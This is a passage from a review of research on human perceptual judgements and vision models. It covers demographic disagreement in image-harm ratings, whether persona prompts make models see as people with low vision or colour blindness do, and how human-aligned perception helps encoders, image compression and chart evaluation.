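People have to judge whether an image is harmful, because no instrument can measure it. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of such judgements on 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands (18 to 27, 28 to 43, and 44 or over) and five ethnic groups (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). After the team excluded people who failed attention checks, 637 raters remained.

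Each rater judged about 50 images, and each image received about 32 responses from at least 20 of the 30 groups. Raters scored each image on a five-point scale for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gave a higher score than a rater from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
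|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Youngest and oldest raters | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the age difference is negligible and the others are small. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 0.57 would mean a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Raters from different groups differed less in their guesses about other people's reactions than in their own reactions.

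Individuals disagreed much more than these group differences suggest. Agreement among all raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Demographics explain little of this disagreement. The most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with other raters was around 0.24, agreement within the group would be only about 0.33.

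Small differences can still change a verdict when a company applies a cut-off. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters that flagged an image if their average score was above a cut-off. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. Women's panels flagged 9 to 14 more images than men's in each of the three categories (bias, violence and explicit content).

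Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias-related images that the wider pool found harmful. An earlier study of similar size, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), found that the youngest raters' judgements of violent images were the furthest from the experts'.

The DIVE team deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so 0.24 probably understates how well people would agree about ordinary images. The raters also saw the prompt with each image, so we can't tell how much they were reacting to its words.

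### Whether appraisals divide people more than measurable properties

SPECS offers the fairest test of whether people disagree more about appraisals than about measurable properties, because the same people judged the same pictures in the same format. Demographic traits made no significant difference to judgements of greenery and the most difference to judgements of safety, which fits that pattern. But the team found no demographic differences for "boring" or "depressing", which are also appraisals.

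Other results contradict the pattern more directly. An instrument can measure whether two wires are the same colour, but people with a colour-vision deficiency consistently disagree with everyone else about some pairs. The size of a circle is also measurable, but Himba villagers and British adults judge it differently. In the Montreal benchmark, the size of a space was among the questions participants agreed on least.

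Whether a developer can safely pool people's judgements may depend less on whether the property is measurable than on whether people differ in something that affects that particular judgement. Women, for example, have reasons to judge a dark street differently from men, but no obvious reason to see more leaves on its trees.

The existing studies can't settle how much people differ in what they see, because they don't share a scale. The Himba results are percentages, the DIVE results are probabilities, and SPECS mostly reports only whether a difference was significant. The studies also chose images differently. NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, kept only the images on which everyone agreed, whereas DIVE favoured images that people disagreed about.

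The street and harm studies also provide almost no evidence on whether individual differences are stable. SPECS participants judged five different pairs for each question, and DIVE raters took part for an average of 37 minutes. Quintana and colleagues didn't screen for colour blindness, so they can't tell whether it affected anyone's answers about greenery.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions by giving the same tasks twice to people from several countries, including some from remote villages. They would test everyone's colour vision, show everyone the same randomly chosen pairs of pictures, and ask questions ranging from which picture has more trees to which looks safer. Participants would repeat the tasks a few weeks later, when they had forgotten most of their answers.

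For each question, the researchers would calculate the three agreement rates. Suppose that for safety, people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, agreed with their own group 68% of the time and with outsiders 66% of the time. Most of the stable differences would then be personal, and a community standard would improve little on the average. If the rates were 80%, 78% and 66%, a community standard would capture nearly all these differences, and fitting a model to each user would add little.

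Such a study would be fairly small and short. With 100 people per group and 40 pairs per question, each group would provide 4,000 repeated answers to every question. That is enough to estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often its members give the same answer both times. The annotators for NIGHTS made about 20 judgements a minute. At that pace, ten questions would take each participant 20 minutes per session.

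## Whether describing a person makes a model see as that person does

If a study like this found large, stable differences between groups, a developer might still be able to serve them all with one model. A persona prompt such as "you have low vision" would be enough if it made the model answer as people with low vision do. It would then matter much less whose judgements had trained the model. Designers also have a practical reason to care, because asking a model to play a deaf viewer is faster and cheaper than recruiting one.

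Researchers have compared the answers models give when assigned personas with real people's answers on several tasks. The personas often change a model's answers but seldom bring them closer to those of the people described.

### Early tests on low vision and colour blindness

Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Not There Yet*, showed up to 25 images to each of 40 people with low vision. Participants described each image and answered six multiple-choice questions about objects, colours and counts. They got 60% of the questions right on average, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 99%. The team then had GPT-4o answer the questions as each participant would.

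| What the prompt included | Agreement with the participant |
|---|---|
| A sighted assistant | 0.59 |
| An unspecified visual impairment | 0.59 |
| The participant's diagnosis or account of their vision | 0.59 |
| Examples of the participant's answers, but nothing about their vision | 0.59 |
| Information about their vision and one example | up to 0.70 |

GPT-4o still answered 92% of the questions correctly when the prompt mentioned only an unspecified impairment, so it agreed with participants mainly where they were right. One of its descriptions mentioned possible plates, tiles and utensils, which seems implausibly detailed for the person it was simulating. Adding one example with both a participant's description of an image and their multiple-choice answers worked best, and using nine examples did no better than using one.

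The rise to 0.70 is encouraging, but GPT-4o may not have been simulating anyone's sight. A version that always answered "I can't tell" agreed with participants 35% of the time, so participants must have given that answer to about a third of the questions. If someone gave it for every question in the example, the model could repeat it for the next image. Natalie and colleagues did not test how well repeating the example's answers would do.

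Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) tested colour-blind personas in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*. They used Ishihara plates, on which coloured dots form a number. On one plate, people with typical colour vision read 8, while people with a red-green deficiency often read 3. The team told each of six models which deficiency it had and asked what number it saw.

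No model gave the expected number on more than 24% of the plates under either red-green persona. Several gave it on only one of the 17 plates (5.9%), and for LLaVA-NeXT and mPLUG-Owl3 that was the plate with a 12 that everyone can read. GPT-4o read 90.5% of the numbers correctly as a typical viewer, and all six models could define the deficiency. Adding a description of the deficiency or an example plate did not consistently improve the results.

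Hayashi and colleagues took the expected numbers from the clinical test and didn't check them with colour-blind people. The models in both studies are also old, and newer ones respond more to personas.

### Why beating a bare prompt is not enough

In the October 2026 paper that included the illusion experiment described earlier, Chen argues that a persona can improve a model's predictions simply because it contains a useful fact. Vision scientists measure print size in logMAR, where larger values mean larger print and each step of 0.1 is one line on an eye chart, or about a 26% change in size. Suppose a woman can identify single letters down to 0.9 but read sentences only down to 1.1. A model without a persona reads everything down to the smallest size in the test, −0.3, and misses her sentence-reading limit by 1.4. If the persona gives her letter acuity as 0.9 and the model stops there,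 the error falls to 0.2.

Anyone could achieve this apparently huge improvement by copying 0.9 from the prompt. Chen therefore compares each persona with the simplest prediction from its stated facts, or with the model's own answers when those facts suggest no obvious prediction. A model that really simulated this woman would have to do at least as well as the copied number. Ideally, it would also predict from her diagnosis that sentences are harder for her than single letters.

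### Fifty-six readers with low vision

Chen ran this test with published measurements of 56 people with low vision. Each persona included one reader's letter acuity, contrast sensitivity (how faint a pattern they can detect) and diagnosis. The model then copied 24 sentences, one for each print size. Every sentence appeared at the same legible size in the image, and the prompt gave its supposed print size as a number. The model could always read the words, so only the persona could cause it to stop copying.

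Without a persona, the three commercial models from the illusion experiment (Gemini, Opus and Sol) copied everything. With a persona, they stopped at or near the stated letter acuity. Gemini was within one chart line of it for 50 of the 56 readers. Using the stated acuity as the prediction gives an average error of 0.15, or about 40% in print size. Gemini and Opus had slightly larger errors, and Sol's was about the same.

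Chen also checked whether the models predicted which readers would do worse than their letter acuity suggested. The models' departures from the stated acuity correlated with the readers' departures at 0.20 at most, too low to distinguish from zero. An ordinary regression using the same three facts reached 0.38 on readers it had not been fitted to, so the prompt held useful information that the models did not use. For example, macular disease damages the centre of vision and makes sentences particularly hard to read, but the personas with that diagnosis read smaller print than the real readers could.

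### Sorting colours as a colour-blind person

In the Farnsworth D-15 test, a person arranges 15 coloured caps in order of hue. People with typical colour vision produce a smooth sequence, while colour-blind people place some very different hues side by side. The pattern of these mistakes depends on which type of cone cell the person lacks.

Chen compared the models' arrangements with group scores from 39 colour-blind people. Each persona specified a type of colour blindness and the missing cone, and each model sorted 20 random layouts for each type. A sorted layout counted as correct if its errors ran in the right direction for that type. The control was the textbook order, which arranges the caps along the one colour dimension the person can still see.

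| Source of the order | Red-blind | Green-blind | Blue-blind | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Opus with persona | 7 | 20 | 17 | 44 |
| Gemini with persona | 2 | 20 | 15 | 37 |

The name of the deficiency is enough for a perfect score, because a model can give the textbook order for it. A score of 44 is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the bare prompt, with which all three commercial models sorted like typical viewers and scored 0. Opus and Gemini usually gave the green-blind order for red-blind personas, as if they had learned one pattern for "red-green colour blindness" and used it for both. Sol scored only 13, worse than the 20 it would have got by giving the green-blind order every time.

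### Subtitles for deaf and hearing viewers

Chen, who works at Netflix, also used an earlier study of subtitle viewers, with 88 to 94 people per task. The viewers were in five groups: hearing English speakers, hearing Polish speakers, hearing Spanish speakers, deaf viewers, and hard-of-hearing viewers. The personas included each participant's language, hearing, age, gender and level of English.

All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, but only 14 of the 27 English viewers did. The models chose two lines under every persona, and every commercial model also chose two lines without one. This default answer therefore matched all of the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers but only about half of the English viewers. If the study had included only deaf and hard-of-hearing people, the personas would have seemed to work perfectly, even though they hadn't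 changed the answer.

The personas did no better on other group differences. Chen excluded comparisons where a model failed to detect the change in the subtitles even without a persona, which left 22 for each model. Human groups clearly differed in seven of these. For example, badly placed line breaks caused more difficulty for Spanish viewers than for English ones. No persona reproduced any of these seven differences.

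In another task, participants saw 30 subtitled frames and chose between two ways of breaking the text into lines, one that kept phrases together and one that split them. People chose the first in 72% of trials, but individuals ranged from 23% to 100%. These differences were stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two halves of each person's choices. The facts in the personas did not predict people's choices, so a model could not have used them to work out each person's preference. It could still have produced a realistic variety of answers, but answers varied 8 to 20 times less across personas than across people, and Opus made the same choice every time.

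For line breaks, then, a personal standard would serve viewers better than a community one.

### Described blur and actual blur

A persona for someone with poor eyesight has to specify what the person can't see, and the model then has to answer without using those details. Chen tested the second step with photographs that could be blurred.

In an earlier experiment, four people with normal vision named the object in greyscale photographs, choosing from 16 categories. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second at one of eight levels of blur. Chen gave 14 models the blurred photographs with no persona, then the clear photographs with a persona whose stated acuity was equivalent to the blur. One persona had 20/165 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what a typical person sees at 165 feet.

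At that level of blur, people named 59% of the objects correctly and Gemini named 61%. When Gemini was given the clear photographs and the persona instead, it named 98% to 99% correctly. At the strongest blur, people could only guess, but the models given the matching persona still got 84% to 98% right. The models reported being less confident but gave the same answers.

Blurring the photographs reduced accuracy in all 14 models, and in seven of them, including the three commercial ones, the loss was about as large as in people. Describing the blur had little or no effect in any model. Chen concludes with reasonable confidence that the loss was less than a fifth of the human loss. For Gemini, Chen also tried two of Natalie and colleagues' prompts, eight examples of human answers, and step-by-step reasoning, but none of them helped.

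The models' errors on blurred photographs only partly overlapped with people's, with an error consistency (κ) of at most 0.35. But two people reached only 0.40 with each other, so the best model's errors matched a person's nearly as well as another person's did.

### What the blur persona changed inside the models

One possible defence of the personas is that a model gives the most likely answer to each question. If 59% of people can still recognise a blurred bear, "bear" is the most likely answer, and a model that always gave it would show no loss.

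The probabilities behind the answers suggest that the models were not simulating a person with poor eyesight. A model doing so would give "bear" a lower probability, even if it remained the first choice. Chen checked four open models and found that the correct object had a probability of 0.94 to 0.95 both with and without the persona. When the photograph was strongly blurred, the probability fell to between 0.05 and 0.10.

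Chen then used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In three open models, a probe could identify the object just as well with the persona as without it, whereas actually blurring the image removed most of the information about the object. The persona came before the image in the prompt, so it could have affected how the model processed the image.

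A second probe estimated how blurred the photograph was, and its estimate rose in step with the actual blur. Describing a person with blurred vision raised the estimate at most 17% as much as blurring the photograph did in one model, and 8% and 4% as much in the other two. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an unrelated persona of the same length had as much effect as the description of blurred vision.

Chen tested whether the probes could detect the effect of text by telling the models to name a different object from the one shown. This changed 82% to 99% of the answers, and the probes detected the change. So weak probes probably don't explain the null result for the persona. Nobody outside the companies can run the same check on Gemini, Opus or Sol, although their answers follow the same pattern.

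### Estimating the effect of blur without showing it

The commercial models could predict how blur affects people. When Chen asked them how accurately people with each level of acuity would name the objects, the drop in accuracy they estimated was 80% (Gemini), 82% (Sol) and 98% (Opus) of the human drop. In the illusion experiment, the models' own answers similarly differed from their estimates of other people's answers.

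A model needs only a general idea of how performance falls as eyesight gets worse to estimate a group's accuracy, but to answer as a member of that group, it has to decide which photographs that person would fail to recognise and what they would mistake them for. The estimates were already less accurate for single photographs, where they showed only 42% to 74% of the drop in human performance.

A developer could build a decision rule from these estimates. For example, if the model predicts 59% accuracy, the rule could make a simulated viewer fail on 41% of photographs. Chen accepts that such a rule could reproduce a group's errors without changing what the model perceives. However, any mistakes in the estimates would carry over to the rule.

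### Personas that describe and judge streets

Personas may have more influence on appraisals, which don't require a model to ignore something plainly visible. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and a version of Gemma 4, annotate 50 urban scenes while playing people who differed in gender, income, politics and personality. Across 24 combinations of these traits, each model produced about 60,000 annotations, each with a caption, a rating from negative to positive and a sentence justifying the rating.

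The personas mostly changed the justifications. In one test, the researchers changed only a persona's income, from low to high, and measured how similar the two texts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | Captions | Justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The prompt required the caption to be written "independently of your persona" and the justification in the persona's own voice, so part of the gap between them comes from the instructions. The prompt's sample answer also included a complaint about the mess left by marches, which could have encouraged political remarks. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the personas see the same street and interpret it differently.

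da Silva and colleagues did not compare the personas with people, and they warn against treating them as simulations of demographic groups. The human evidence gives another reason for caution. Income made the most difference to the personas' justifications and gender made the least, whereas in the SPECS street survey, gender produced significant differences more often than any other demographic trait. The comparison is loose, because the survey asked people to choose between streets and the personas explained an overall rating. Still, a planner who relied on these personas could easily overlook the disagreement between men and women about which streets look safe.

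### Personas that cannot read charts

Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, gave Claude 4.6 Sonnet a standard 53-question chart-reading test, using personas with different levels of chart literacy. The low-literacy persona was described as someone who rarely encountered charts and struggled with most kinds beyond simple bar charts. The high-literacy persona worked with charts professionally.

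| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Low-literacy persona | 0.75 |
| Medium-literacy persona | 0.73 |
| High-literacy persona | 0.75 |
| The model without a persona | 0.69 |
| People on average | about 0.65 |

Comparing the low-literacy persona with the human average makes the persona look better than it was. Panda defined low literacy as at most 27 correct answers, on a scale taken from a 54-question version of the test, so the persona should have scored about 0.5 or less. A designer who used the persona to check a chart might wrongly conclude that inexperienced readers could understand it.

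The model's pattern of answers was also less like people's with any of the three personas than with no persona. The low and high personas did not differ on the same questions as weak and strong human readers do.

The personas did slightly better on appraisals. When Panda asked how attractive three charts were, every persona ranked them in the same order as people did, while the model without a persona did not. The personas' ratings were still 0.6 to 1.4 points too high on a seven-point scale, and three charts are too few to rule out luck in the ranking.

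### Changing the image or giving examples

Changing the image worked much better than describing the viewer, at least for groups. When Chen altered the colours of the D-15 caps to match what each type of colour-blind person would see, the commercial models scored 54 to 59 out of 60 without a persona. This success was largely due to the formula that altered the colours, since the models only had to sort the colours they were given.

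The same approach can be used for low vision. In *Simulating Visibility and Reading Performance in Low Vision*, Xiong, Lei and colleagues examined whether filtering text to match a reader's acuity and contrast sensitivity could reproduce how people with low vision read. Chen applied this kind of filter to the sentences in the reading test. In five of seven models, it brought the average reading limit within about one chart line of the human average.

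The filter did worse for individuals. In all seven models, the error for each reader was one to two chart lines larger than the error from using their letter acuity as the prediction. The filter is based on only two measurements, and neither records damage to the centre of someone's vision.

Examples of a person's judgements can capture individual differences that nobody has measured separately. In the line-break task, Chen showed the models 10 of a participant's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. The models were right 72% to 76% of the time, and Gemini and Opus now varied as much as real people did. The examples worked equally well without the persona. But a simple predictor using the same 10 choices was right 74% of the time, so the models added little.

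Natalie and colleagues, by contrast, found that examples helped only when the prompt also described the person's vision. The difference may come from the tasks. Ten choices about line breaks show a preference fairly directly, but a wrong answer about one image could come from poor eyesight or carelessness, and the description indicates which is more likely. Natalie and colleagues also used GPT-4o, which is much older than the models Chen used, so the two results may not conflict.

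Examples are more useful than filters for appraisals, because no filter can make a photograph of a street show how a nervous pedestrian sees it. Examples take some effort to collect, but less than the 45-minute photo arrangements used to personalise DreamSim. Natalie and colleagues estimate that a person needs about 15 minutes to describe their vision and answer questions about a single image.

### What would overturn the result

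Chen tested short personas written from a template. A fuller description might work better, though in Natalie and colleagues' study, participants' detailed accounts of their own sight helped GPT-4o no more than a bare diagnosis did. Longer descriptions might help more with appraisals, where answers depend partly on a person's history, which a diagnosis or an age cannot convey.

Some of the human groups were also very small. The blur experiment had four people, the colour data included four blue-blind people, and each subtitle group had between 9 and 27 viewers. This matters most for the subtitles, because with 27 English viewers, the true share who prefer two lines could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%. It matters less for the blur result, because people's accuracy fell to chance while the models' barely changed, and a larger group would hardly alter that contrast.

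A clear target for future models on the reading test is to predict, from a persona, which readers do worse than their letter acuity suggests, with a correlation above the regression's 0.38. In the colour test, red-blind personas would have to stop producing the green-blind order. For subtitles, personas would have to reproduce the differences between groups, including the English viewers' greater tolerance of three lines. Success on tasks whose answers appear in textbooks would be weaker evidence, because Gemini already gives the usual human answers to well-known illusions when given a young-adult persona.

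A model with image-editing tools might also avoid the problem by blurring a copy of the photograph to match a user's stated acuity, such as 20/165, and answering from that copy. Chen's results suggest that this would work fairly well for the average person with that acuity, but less well for someone whose eyesight the number describes badly.

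## Whether human-like perception makes a model more useful

An assistant that answers from a blurred copy of a photograph gives up information, which makes sense only if the user gains something in return. Human-like perception could make a model more useful in three ways. It might improve performance on ordinary tasks, such as counting objects or finding a product. It might help the model predict what people will see, which is useful for designing charts or compressing photographs. It might also make the model easier to understand. The evidence for these benefits varies in strength and comes from different kinds of human judgement.

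### Counting, searching and classifying

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether training an encoder on similarity judgements helps it with tasks other than predicting similarity. They fine-tuned five widely used encoders (DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SynCLR) and the three-encoder combination behind DreamSim on 13,900 triplets from NIGHTS, using DreamSim's loss, and compared each with its original version.

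| Task | Comparisons in which the fine-tuned version did better | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | CLIP's average error on one test fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81 |
| Finding a garment in a shop's pictures | 18 of 18 | The combination's first result was right 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5% |
| Outlining objects | 16 of 20 | DINO labelled 60.2% of pixels correctly on one test, up from 54.8% |
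| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 | DINO's error on one test fell from 4.90 to 4.79 |
| Classifying ordinary photographs | 7 of 42 | DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds fell from 95.9% to 89.7% |

Only DINO and DINOv2 were tested on outlining and depth, and DINOv2 accounted for nearly all the losses in performance. It had already been trained on images from several of the test collections, so fine-tuning on other data may have weakened what it had learned from them.

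In one experiment, an encoder picked the three labelled images most similar to a new one, and OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, used them to classify the new image. OpenFlamingo was more accurate, even for medical images, when a fine-tuned encoder chose the examples. The same was true of a second VLM, IDEFICS2. The VLMs themselves hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the encoder finding better examples.

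A second test complicates the counting result. In the main test, each encoder's estimate came from the known counts of the images it found most similar. Sundaram and colleagues also trained a classifier on the embeddings to name the exact number of objects, and five of the six encoders did worse on this test after fine-tuning, with SynCLR's accuracy falling from 90.9% to 81.7%. They rightly object that a classification score treats a miss by one object the same as a miss by five. But fine-tuning may also have moved images with similar numbers of objects closer together without adding any information about the exact number.

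That would explain the rest of the table too. Search depends on which images the model places close together, so it benefits when closeness matches the similarities people notice. Telling two breeds of terrier apart depends on small differences between pictures that look alike, and training on human similarity judgements can shrink those differences. Sundaram and colleagues explain the losses on fine distinctions in much the same way.

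Most encoders did slightly worse at classifying medical images directly. On slides of lymph node tissue, four encoders lost between 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points and two gained less than one point. On retinal photographs, most lost a point or less (leaving out one figure that looks like a misprint). The NIGHTS annotators had compared computer-generated pictures of everyday things, so there was little reason to expect their judgements to help with detecting tumours.

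### Which human judgements help

Any extra training might have produced these gains, so Sundaram and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 13,900 triplets from each of three other sources. Two of these, THINGS and BAPPS, contained human judgements. In BAPPS, people had compared distorted image patches. The third source was ImageNet, where they used category labels to build triplets of two photographs from one category and one from another.

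NIGHTS gave the largest gains in counting and garment search. BAPPS and the category labels made little difference, and THINGS made the encoders worse. The researchers suggest that NIGHTS suits these tasks because its images differ in pose, layout, colour and number of objects. The distortions in BAPPS are too slight for an encoder to learn about these properties, and the THINGS judgements mostly concern the kind of object shown.

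Even with NIGHTS, too much training reduced the benefit. Performance on garment search rose quickly but began to fall after about 1,000 training steps, although it stayed above the starting point.

The THINGS judgements can be useful, since AligNet drew on them and improved classification in most of its tests. The training method therefore seems to matter as well as the choice of judgements.

### Starting with perceptual judgements

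Fine-tuning adds human judgements to a model that has already been trained. In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed this order with a small version of CLIP. They first trained its image encoder on the human judgements in NIGHTS, which took about three GPU-hours. They then trained the whole model on 15 million captioned web images, which took about 3,800 GPU-hours. A control model skipped the first stage and started from random weights.

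The researchers tested both models without further training, by comparing each image's embedding with those of the category names. The model that had started with NIGHTS was more accurate on 23 of 29 datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on five. On ImageNet it scored 18.9%, against 15.1% for the control. On one standard collection, it found the right picture for a caption 18.0% of the time, against 14.7% for the control.

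This is a striking gain from three GPU-hours, but there are reasons for caution. Both models were weak compared with an earlier system that Hu and colleagues cite, which reached 85.2% on ImageNet in the same kind of test. They also note that the random starting point alone can change ImageNet accuracy by several percentage points, yet they report only one result for each model. One lucky start could help on many datasets at once, so winning on 23 doesn't rule out chance. No control model trained on the NIGHTS images without the human answers, so some of the gain might come from the images themselves.

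Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished control model on NIGHTS. It learned to predict the human choices 91% of the time, but the share of images for which it found the right caption fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. Fine-tuning had changed the image embeddings while the text encoder stayed fixed, so the image embeddings no longer matched the text embeddings. Sundaram's group wouldn't have seen this problem, because their tests of CLIP used only its image encoder.

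### Compressing photographs for human viewers

Human-like perception is more directly useful in image compression. A program that shrinks a photograph has to discard some information, and it should discard what viewers won't miss. People readily notice damage to faces and text but are much less sensitive to changes in grass or fur.

Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VLIC*, a paper presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, used a VLM to judge what viewers would notice. Their system turns a photograph into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code with some randomness, so two attempts give slightly different results. Training on these attempts worked as follows:

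1. The decoder produced two reconstructions from the same code.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the original and both reconstructions, described the differences, and gave a score from −5 (the first is much better) to 5 (the second is much better).
3. It scored the pair again in the opposite order, and the whole procedure ran three times with different random seeds. The majority decided the winner.
4. LPIPS, an older measure of image difference calibrated on human judgements, also picked a winner. The researchers discarded the pair if the two disagreed.
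5. Training made the system more likely to produce reconstructions like the winner.

Sargent and colleagues checked whether Gemini was a suitable judge by comparing its choices with people's on BAPPS and on 5,401 pairs of compressed photographs. The table shows how often each judge matched people's combined answer. For the "one person" row, they compared one held-out rater with the others.

| Judge | Distorted patches (BAPPS) | Compressed photographs |
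|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 83.8% |
| LPIPS | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| DreamSim | 68.1% | Not tested |

Gemini can beat one person on compressed photographs because the reconstructions were very similar and individual raters often guessed. But LPIPS, a small network that needs far less compute, matched Gemini on BAPPS and beat it by more than eight points on compressed photographs.

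Adding Gemini to LPIPS still helped slightly. People compared the compressed pictures in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices to Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. At the stronger compression setting, the version trained with both Gemini and LPIPS scored 858 and the version trained with LPIPS alone scored 838, which means people would prefer the first version's pictures about 53% of the time. At the weaker setting, the scores were 1112 and 1103, which corresponds to about 51%. The finished system generally did better than three of the four rival systems, and it was strongest on a collection with many faces and a lot of text. The fourth rival beat it on a set of 30 photographs.

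Gemini was least reliable when the reconstructions were nearly identical. In one example, it chose whichever reconstruction came second, and its explanation was better whiskers in one order and better flower texture in the other. Asking a VLM to compare two pictures in both orders catches this kind of error, which a single comparison would miss.

The system also scored worse than some rivals on pixel-by-pixel accuracy. Sargent and colleagues consider this appropriate because their goal was to satisfy viewers. That is reasonable for holiday photographs, but a dermatologist looking at a photograph of a mole needs to see the mole's actual edge. If two reconstructions from the same code differ in detail, at least some of that detail didn't come from the original, however convincing it looks.

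### Standing in for the viewers of a chart

A designer who asks a VLM whether a chart will be readable wants it to have trouble where readers would. High accuracy could be a disadvantage, because a model that can read every chart will also rate confusing ones as readable. Athreya and Malladi tested whether accurate models also make human-like mistakes. They gave 45 models the silhouettes and the object odd-one-out task described earlier, and also had them pick the odd one out among three chart colours and count the differently coloured groups of points in a scatterplot.

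On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the average of the ten people. Only four of those 34 reached the level of error consistency found between people: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38, so accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a model failed where people do.

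The count of four is approximate. There were only 80 silhouettes, and five more of the accurate models came within 0.03 of the ceiling, a difference far too small to separate them from those four. It is safer to say that a minority of accurate models make roughly human-like mistakes.

Models that were human-like on one task often weren't on another. The rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

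| Model | Silhouette accuracy | Silhouette error consistency (κ) | Agreement with people on colours | Agreement with people on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.49 | Not reported | 0.86 |
| Always naming the same position | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
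| GPT-5 Nano | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes but did barely better on objects than a model that always names the same position. GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, was close to the best on objects. Newer versions weren't reliably more human-like. Error consistency fell from 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for its successor, Opus 4.7.

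Results on the tasks agree weakly partly because the tasks measure different things. Athreya and Malladi had no individual human answers for the scatterplot task, so they scored models against the true number of groups. A low correlation between that task and the others could simply mean that a model that counts groups accurately doesn't necessarily answer like a person.

They advise testing a model on the specific judgement it will have to make. Someone choosing line colours for a graph should check how closely the model agrees with people on colours and ignore its score on silhouettes. Even that doesn't test the model on a whole chart, since none of the four tasks included axes or a legend.

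Different models can also suit different jobs. On silhouettes, a designer who wants a model to stand in for viewers would prefer Claude Opus 4.6, while someone who wants a second opinion on their own judgement would prefer Claude Sonnet 5, because it was more accurate and shared fewer human errors. A stand-in may not need to make those errors itself, since the models in Chen's experiments could estimate how often people in general would misjudge an illusion.

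### Training that makes a model more human-like

If human-like mistakes don't come automatically with accuracy, a developer who wants them needs to know what produces them. Chang Ortega and colleagues studied one possible ingredient. Discriminative training teaches a network to name what is in an image, while generative training teaches it which images are likely to exist at all. For an image x and a label y, the two fit together in one equation:

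log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right is discriminative and the second is generative. The researchers trained 11 networks with the same architecture and varied a weight α from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). Earlier comparisons had usually used different architectures, which made it hard to attribute any difference to the training goal.

On all six tests of human-likeness, the best network lay somewhere in between.

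| What the test compares with people | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a picture matter for recognising the object | About 0.3 |
| Similarity of distorted patches, how glossy a surface looks, errors on altered photographs, and preference for shape over texture | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| How answers are spread over categories for ambiguous pictures | About 0.8 |

The weakness of the purely generative network (α = 1) was partly to be expected, because four of the six tests depend on naming categories and that network never learns labels. A more informative result is that adding some generative training to discriminative training improved performance in every test.

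Mixing the two goals didn't make the networks fully human-like. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best mixed networks identified it by shape nearly 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. On errors with altered photographs, they were still behind large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which learned from far more data.

Since the best α varies by test, a developer has to decide which kind of human-likeness matters before choosing its value. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a more human-like model may reproduce human errors and overconfidence, so they don't treat human-likeness as a guarantee of safety or fairness.

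### Whether people can understand the model

A doctor or an engineer may want to know what a vision model is responding to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can work this out for six encoders. Two were older networks trained on labelled photographs, and four were newer general-purpose encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3).

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each input with only a few active units, to split each encoder's internal activity into thousands of features. One feature might respond to traffic lights. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with maps of where it responded. In one experiment they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture, and in the other they described the feature in words. The analysis covered about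 13,400 answers from 377 people.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the older network scored 86, while the four newer encoders of the same size scored between 71 and 80. People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident describing DINOv2's features, although it had the lowest clicking score.

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that correlated with these scores across the six encoders. They measured how plausible a description was by using CLIP embeddings to compare it with the image regions that activated the feature.

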